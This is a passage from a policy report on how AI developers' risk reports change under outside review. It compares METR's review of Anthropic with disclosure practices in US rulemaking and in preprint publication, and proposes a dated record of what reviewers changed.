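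The definition of the threshold also matters. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed by October. If overall progress had exactly doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 1). This would cross the threshold under Anthropic's policy, but not under a policy based only on the acceleration caused by AI.

#### From ten times too little to just below two

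Anthropic's position had changed a great deal since April, when it thought a doubling would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research took this to mean a rise from about 4 times to about 40 times. In informal October polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That is three times the April figure and far below 40, but METR judged that progress had roughly doubled.

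This suggests that Anthropic's April estimate set the threshold too high, as Redwood Research had argued. But METR considered the polls very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions and people judge their own productivity poorly. Hiring and other factors unrelated to AI also contributed to the faster progress. The change in Anthropic's view could reflect the criticism, new measurements, or the arrival of Mythos 5 and Model 2.

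METR appears to have changed its mind too. Mowshowitz writes that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Scores from unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a one-time jump with Mythos Preview. A sceptic could still have argued for the one-time jump from public models alone. When a reviewer learns this much from a developer's private data, the developer is influencing the reviewer, and any later agreement between them would partly reflect that influence.

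#### What the private version does to the comparison

METR said the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, which closely resembles what Anthropic had written in its private report. METR therefore disagreed more with Anthropic's public wording than with its private view. METR's access began on 12 August, two days before the public report came out, so its work had almost no time to shape either version.

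This is a serious problem for anyone comparing only public reports. Anthropic had considered a doubling plausible before METR published anything on the August report. But if Anthropic's next report puts the acceleration at "about 2", readers would see that Anthropic found it had not reached the threshold, METR disagreed, and Anthropic then changed its finding. That would look like a clear case of influence. METR could take credit for making Anthropic's view public, which is valuable, but not for giving Anthropic that view.

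Anthropic's public estimate of the speed-up rose gradually in its later system cards. According to Mowshowitz, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more. The card for a newer Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and METR's analysis, which included further unreleased models, raised it to about 1.9. Someone who compared only the August report and its successor would miss these intermediate figures and could attribute the whole change to METR's November review.

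### Anthropic's response and the next report

Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to either review. Its most direct public response was a post on X by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

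McCandlish said that he shared many of METR's conclusions, which leaves open whether he held them before METR's review. The private August report suggests that he may already have held at least one.

Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. It will be a better test of METR's influence than the August report was, because readers already know several of METR's objections and part of Anthropic's private position. For instance, they can check whether Anthropic tests its methods' ability to detect a higher level of misalignment risk. A new finding on research speed would be weaker evidence of METR's influence, unless Anthropic explains what changed its mind.

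## Rules that require a record of what review changed

Anthropic may address some of METR's criticisms in its next risk report, but no rule requires it to tell the public which changes it made because of them. US government agencies have had a similar duty since 1993. In science, researchers have measured how papers change between their first public draft and journal publication. Experience in both fields suggests what a record of changes could reveal about AI developers and how it could fail.

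### The duty to disclose in US rulemaking

Before a US federal agency issues an important regulation, it sends a draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA can clear the draft with or without changes, return it for reconsideration, or encourage the agency to withdraw it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), OIRA had reviewed 500 to 700 significant proposed and final rules a year since 1994.

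Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires both sides to disclose what happened. The Center for Effective Government's *GAO Finds OMB Regulatory Review Not Well Documented* describes the main duties:

- The agency must identify the substantive changes it made to the rule during OIRA's review.
- The agency must identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion.
- OIRA must disclose the documents it exchanged with the agency.

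The order requires the agency to state who prompted a change, whereas someone studying Anthropic's reports has to infer from dates and similar wording whether METR prompted one.

#### How well agencies complied

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 122 regulatory actions by four agencies responsible for the environment, transport, housing and workplace safety. It counted the proposed and final versions of a rule as separate actions. GAO's *Regulatory Reform* (1998) found that only about a quarter of these actions had documentation of all the changes OIRA suggested.

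| What the agencies had made public | Changes during OIRA's review | Changes OIRA suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Complete documentation | 26% | 24% |
| Some documentation, possibly incomplete | 30% | 17% |
| No documentation | 44% | 59% |

Agencies found it harder to attribute changes than to list them. For at least 15% of the actions (59% minus 44%), agencies recorded some changes in the public file but did not indicate whether OIRA had suggested any.

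The 59% does not measure how often agencies violated the order because, as GAO pointed out, the order does not specifically require an agency to record that nothing changed. An empty file could mean that OIRA cleared the draft without changes, or that the agency made substantial changes and kept no record. A one-line entry reading "no changes" would have let readers tell the two cases apart.

Clearer instructions might also have helped. In 2009, sixteen years after the order, GAO studied 12 rules and found that agencies attributed changes inconsistently and disagreed about which ones they had to document, as it told Congress in 2016. GAO recommended that the White House budget office give agencies more guidance, and the office generally agreed.

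#### How much OIRA changed

GAO's *OMB's Role in Reviews of Agencies' Draft Rules* (2003) examined OIRA's effect on 85 rules from nine health, safety or environmental agencies. The Congressional Research Service reports that OIRA significantly affected over a third of them. Most often, though, OIRA suggested changes to the explanatory language in the preamble, which introduces and justifies a rule. In the terms used earlier for AI reviews, these were changes to the wording or the argument.

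The share among all the rules OIRA reviewed was probably lower than a third, because GAO wanted detail on rules that agencies had withdrawn or changed or that OIRA had returned. A study of AI reviews could make the same mistake if it concentrated on cases where a developer had visibly changed its report.

OIRA also influenced some rules before the official review began. An agency could show OIRA a draft informally, revise it, and only then submit it. Comparing the submitted draft with the final rule would miss those revisions. After GAO's 2003 report, Senators Joe Lieberman and Richard Durbin wrote to OIRA's head that such practices "circumvent the transparency" the order was meant to achieve, and asked how he could justify changes made "behind closed doors". *OMB Violates President's Executive Order on Transparency in Rulemaking*, by the watchdog group POGO, reproduces their letter. AI developers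 can also revise a draft in response to a reviewer's informal comments before the formal review begins. METR, for example, commented informally on early drafts of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report.

### Preprints and their published versions

Scientists often post a paper online as a preprint before a journal sends it to expert referees. Because the preprint stays public, anyone can compare it with the published article. Several research teams made such comparisons systematically during the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors and governments relied on preprints.

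*Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 119 preprints of trials that later appeared in journals. The researchers checked each preprint against its journal article for substantial differences in outcomes, analyses, sample size, results and conclusion. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* covers clinical studies posted on a large medical preprint site and compares their sample sizes, main outcomes, results and interpretations. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* covers 139 studies of treatments and other interventions that had more than one public version.

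| Studies compared | Pairs or studies with some difference | Conclusion or interpretation differed |
|---|---|---|
| 119 COVID-19 trials | 54.6% | 1.7% |
| Clinical studies on medRxiv | 25.8% | 3.8% |
| 139 studies of COVID-19 interventions | 45% | 24% |

The last figure is much higher partly because the researchers counted changes to the conclusion of the abstract, the short summary at the top of a paper, including changes between preprint versions. Of the 139 studies, 91 had several preprint versions and only 66 had both a preprint and a journal article. Some authors had therefore changed their conclusions in papers that no journal had published.

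The conclusions of the 119 trials seldom changed, even when the results did. The result for the main outcome differed between the preprint and the published article in 33 trials (28%), but the conclusion differed in only two. Differences from the preprint were more common in the most prominent journals (69% of articles) than in other journals (44%), yet none of the 49 articles in the most prominent journals had a different conclusion. If stricter peer review explains the extra differences, it improved the analyses without changing the conclusions.

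Other revisions concerned presentation. *An evaluation of the preprints* compares 60 early papers on the 2022 mpox outbreak with their published versions. The authors changed some aspect of their methods in 44 of them. In 25, they highlighted different results in the abstract, more often by adding results than removing them.

None of these figures measures the referees' effect alone, because authors may also have corrected their own mistakes or continued collecting data. In the study of COVID-19 interventions, 18 of the 54 changes in results came with a change in sample size, which suggests that new patients explain many of them. To isolate the effect of review, a researcher would also need the referees' reports and the authors' replies.

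### What carries over to AI, and what does not

A reviewer of AI risk reports has less power than a journal or OIRA. A journal can reject a paper, which gives authors a strong reason to satisfy the referees, and OIRA can return a rule. METR can only criticise a report, which Anthropic is free to publish unchanged. The rates at which rules and papers change are therefore poor forecasts for risk reports, and are probably too high for criticism of the same quality.

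Comparing preprints with their published versions also misses part of a journal's influence, because it leaves out papers that were never published. About a quarter of medRxiv preprints never appear in a journal. If referees rejected some of these because their conclusions were wrong, peer review had its greatest effect on papers missing from the comparison. A non-binding review of an AI risk report doesn't create this gap, since the developer can publish the report anyway. But if the developer can veto the review or silently withdraw from it, the review itself may be missing from the record.

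Changes in the final conclusion would be a slow way to measure influence in AI. Suppose that each reviewed risk report has the same chance of a changed conclusion as a COVID-19 trial, 1.7%. The probability that at least one of ten reports changes is

1 − (1 − 0.017)¹⁰ ≈ 16%

At two reports a year, a developer would most likely go five years without review changing a conclusion, even though review might have substantially changed more than half of its reports in other ways. At the 24% rate from the study of interventions, the probability of at least one changed conclusion in that time would be about 94%. The result depends heavily on what counts as a changed conclusion, which is a good reason to record changes at every level and to fix the definitions in advance.

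The compliance problems apply more directly to AI developers. Agencies often failed to produce a complete record even though a president had ordered one and specified its contents. A developer that volunteers a record has more freedom to leave things out. But it has only a few risk reports a year to document, and its reviewer can publish a competing account, as METR did with OpenAI's list of recommendations.

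### What AI developers have to disclose now

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A sentence naming the evaluators and the tests they ran would probably satisfy that last requirement. The developer does not have to publish the evaluators' own reports, say what it did about them, or release a draft.

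The law requires these large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, but only for risks from their internal use of models. If a developer files one summary before an outside review and another after it, the state can compare the two conclusions. The public can't make this comparison because the filings are exempt from the state's public records law.

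The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same wording about third-party evaluators, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states require identical transparency reports. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states let developers remove trade secrets and other sensitive material from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify each redaction as far as they can and keep the unredacted information for five years. That obligation covers the published document but not the draft that came before it.

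#### Audits of compliance

Legislators have considered stronger rules. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not require them. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would require large developers to hire an outside verifier each year.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by passing what DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. From 2028, a large developer must have an independent auditor check each year whether it complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, which must include recommendations for improving compliance.

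The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, gives more detail. The auditor would see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and explain any material deviation from the rules. The developer could pay the auditor but could not make payment depend on the result. Neither that version nor DLA Piper's account of the final law mentions a duty to answer the recommendations.

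These audits also differ from METR's reviews because an auditor could confirm that a developer carried out every step in its framework without judging whether "low" was the right rating. But if the framework included a promise about outside review, such as answering every critical issue in writing, the auditor could check whether the developer kept it. In New York, the state could then seek a penalty if the developer broke that promise.

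Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it will use separate documents where legal requirements differ from the policy. A commitment to external review that appears only in the policy may therefore fall outside these laws and not bind the company the way its legal framework does.

#### Disclosure to regulators in Europe

The EU AI Act requires companies to make disclosures directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company that signs sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models. The report includes any available reports from independent outside evaluators and explains whether and how their input informed the decision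 to go ahead with the model.

This last requirement comes closer than anything in the American laws to making a company report whether review mattered. But the report goes to the regulator, and the company has to publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The chapter also doesn't require the company to disclose what it concluded before the review, so the AI Office may have to trust the company's account of the review's influence.

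#### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic asks more of its reviewers than any of these laws requires. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a full external review must cover whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. The reviewer also judges the redactions, including whether any is material to a disagreement. Anthropic asks for a public report and restricts only the disclosure of confidential information, so a reviewer may criticise the company's conduct during the review.

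Anthropic expanded the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role on 29 April 2026 by giving it the power to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers. The approval power makes it harder for executives to choose a friendly reviewer. However, a review that the trust requests may be private, and the public might then never learn of it.

The policy does not require Anthropic to answer the reviewer. In each new Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report, but it does not have to say what it did about outside criticism or publish the draft. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, and the firm could find full compliance even if Anthropic had ignored every objection.

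| Rule | Reviewer's involvement | Reviewer's findings | Developer's response | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public summary | No explicit duty | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public summary | No explicit duty | No | No |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Public | Public, with redactions | No stated duty | No |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | To the regulator | Available reports, to the regulator | Effect on the decision, to the regulator | No |
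| Anthropic's policy | Public in a required full review | Public in a required full review | No | No |

Some evaluators set their own disclosure rules. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR listed the non-public material it had used and tried to mark every place where that material informed its conclusions. These disclosures show readers what the reviewer knew, but not how the developer responded to the review. Only the developer can add that, because only the developer knows why it changed the report.

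### What a sufficient record would contain

A sufficient record must include the developer's dated conclusion before review, the review, a response to each of the reviewer's points, and the final conclusion. A reader could then see what the developer had been prepared to say, what the reviewer objected to, and how the developer explains any difference between its two conclusions.

In an invented example, two executives approve a draft on 1 March that rates a model's biological risk as "very low". The review arrives on 10 March. On 24 March, the developer publishes the rating "low" with the following record.

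| Reviewer's point | Had anyone else raised it? | Developer's response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with 20 volunteers is too small to support "very low". | No | Accepted | The rating rises to "low". |
| Nobody tested the model in Chinese. | Yes, internal reviewers on 27 February | Accepted | The developer adds a test that it had already planned. |
| "Novice" should include people with a biology degree. | No | Declined, because another category covers them | Nothing |
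| The filter misses some coded requests. | Yes, a security contractor on 5 March | Partly accepted | The developer repairs the filter for two of three codes. |

The second column addresses the most common rival explanation, that the developer's own staff would have made the same change. A reader can credit the reviewer with the new rating with some confidence, but not with the test in Chinese. The developer should also list any new test results or incidents between 1 March and 24 March, since any of these could have led to the higher rating. It should write "nothing" where nothing changed, which the US order did not require.

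The developer could still give a false account by crediting a reviewer it wants to please or by claiming that its own staff had already spotted an embarrassing mistake. The reviewer should therefore see the table before publication and add a note wherever it disagrees. The two accounts can differ, as METR's and OpenAI's counts for gpt-oss-120b did.

Nearly every part of this record already exists somewhere. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gives the date of the draft the company sent for review. METR publishes reviews that list objections one by one. OpenAI has published reasons for declining advice. Two Anthropic executives approve each Risk Report before it goes to the board, and the date of their approval would be a natural date for the earlier conclusion.

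Anthropic keeps a partial record of what feedback changed in its scaling policy. In April 2026, it reported that readers had found two passages unclear. One could have meant either a doubling of AI progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic stated which meaning it had intended and explained the correction. Doing the same for a risk report would require one entry for each of the reviewer's points.

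A record that starts on 1 March misses changes that staff made earlier because they expected a review. The developer could reduce this gap by also recording the first rating its specialists proposed. If the specialists had proposed "very low" in January and the executives approved "low" in March, readers would know that the rating changed before the reviewer commented, though not why.

### Objections to publishing such a record

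OpenAI treats the content of its drafts as confidential, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's November assessment. Readers could still follow a change from "very low" to "low" without seeing the whole draft. To protect trade secrets, the developer could publish only its earlier rating, a summary of its reasons and its responses, and describe any redactions in the way state laws already require for other documents.

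The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the private draft, so that it can prove later that it did not alter the text. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a different code. If the developer publishes the hash on 1 March, a regulator who receives the draft in June can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the same. The public cannot learn the draft's content from the hash. However, a developer could publish hashes of five drafts and later produce only the most convenient one, so it should register one draft per review.

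After an accident, a lawyer could use the record to show a court that a reviewer had warned the developer and that the developer had declined the advice. California and New York also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and DLA Piper puts the maximum penalty for a first violation at $1 million. A developer might respond to these legal risks by commissioning fewer reviews or asking for vaguer ones.

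The record could also help the developer. Both laws exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a reason written down at the time is better evidence of good faith than an explanation written after an accident. But the record would also expose a developer that had no sensible reason for rejecting the advice, and some company lawyers will still be worried. A legislature that wants frank records could limit how courts may use them, though this would put people whom the developer has harmed at some disadvantage.

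Employees who expect outsiders to read a draft may leave out doubts that their managers need to hear, which is a good reason to keep early drafts private. The US order requires a comparison only between the draft that an agency formally submits and the rule it announces. AI developers could likewise disclose only the version they send to reviewers, so that staff could still argue freely in earlier versions.

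Experience with preprints is mildly encouraging, because publishing a first version evidently doesn't prevent authors from changing their work. In more than half of the COVID-19 trials, the preprint and the published article differed substantially, even though authors know that anyone can compare the two. Publishing a first version may still make authors more cautious in what they write in it, but these comparisons could not detect that.

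**Drafts written for show** are harder to prevent. A developer that intends to publish "low" could send the reviewer a draft rated "very low", accept the predictable objection, and appear responsive. Or it could settle the serious disputes by phone beforehand, so that the official draft needs no changes and the review appears to have had no effect. The senators' complaint about OIRA shows that informal contacts can undermine a disclosure rule even when the rule applies to both sides.

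Two requirements would make this harder. The draft should be one that the responsible executives have approved for publication, so that they would have to put their names to any deliberate overstatement. The developer and reviewer should also log the date and subject of each earlier contact. This log would matter at Anthropic, which usually seeks outside feedback while drafting. A developer and reviewer could still agree to hide a conversation, but an employee of either organisation could expose the omission.

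### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

A complete record could show that Anthropic changed its rating because of METR without showing that METR was right. Cotra is more concerned with how to tell whether a risk assessment is right. She argues that the field most needs far more concrete evidence about the danger of losing control of AI and what companies are doing to manage it.

Cotra wants outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for creative ways to test them, and publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator had not lied about its observations, but they could judge for themselves what the observations meant.

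**Companies could learn from each other.** Researchers at AI companies already study competitors' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas about training and monitoring, but find too little detail to copy what works. Cotra says competitors face legal and social difficulties in sharing such details privately, and that people have tried with little success. Publication lets every company see the same evidence at once and know that the others have seen it.

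Independent scientists could take part in the debate on safety standards, but they currently know too little about the companies' systems to contribute much. Cotra thinks they would weigh safety against speed differently, because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, while faster progress would benefit them much less than it benefits the companies' employees.

**Outsiders could judge the evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was thorough or superficial. An evaluator that has to publish its methods and evidence will find it harder to favour a company, and the company gains less from choosing a friendly one.

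Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible, since evaluators have limited time and companies have legitimate secrets. Her example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she can.

The first benefit Cotra names conflicts with Anthropic's main argument for redaction. She wants competitors to learn enough from a report to copy useful safety practices, while Anthropic fears that they will learn how to develop AI faster. The two aims are compatible when the evidence concerns, say, how often a monitor misses a dangerous action, but they conflict when it concerns how AI speeds up research, because the facts that reveal the danger may also help a competitor. Showing that kind of evidence confidentially to a reader such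 as a regulator may be the best available substitute for publishing it, although this would provide none of the open debate that Cotra wants.

Publishing the evidence would also make it harder to isolate any one reviewer's influence. If 30 scientists can read the same test results, several may object to the same flaw, and the developer may have noticed it too. But readers would have less need to know who deserved credit, because they could check for themselves whether the evidence supported the developer's rating.
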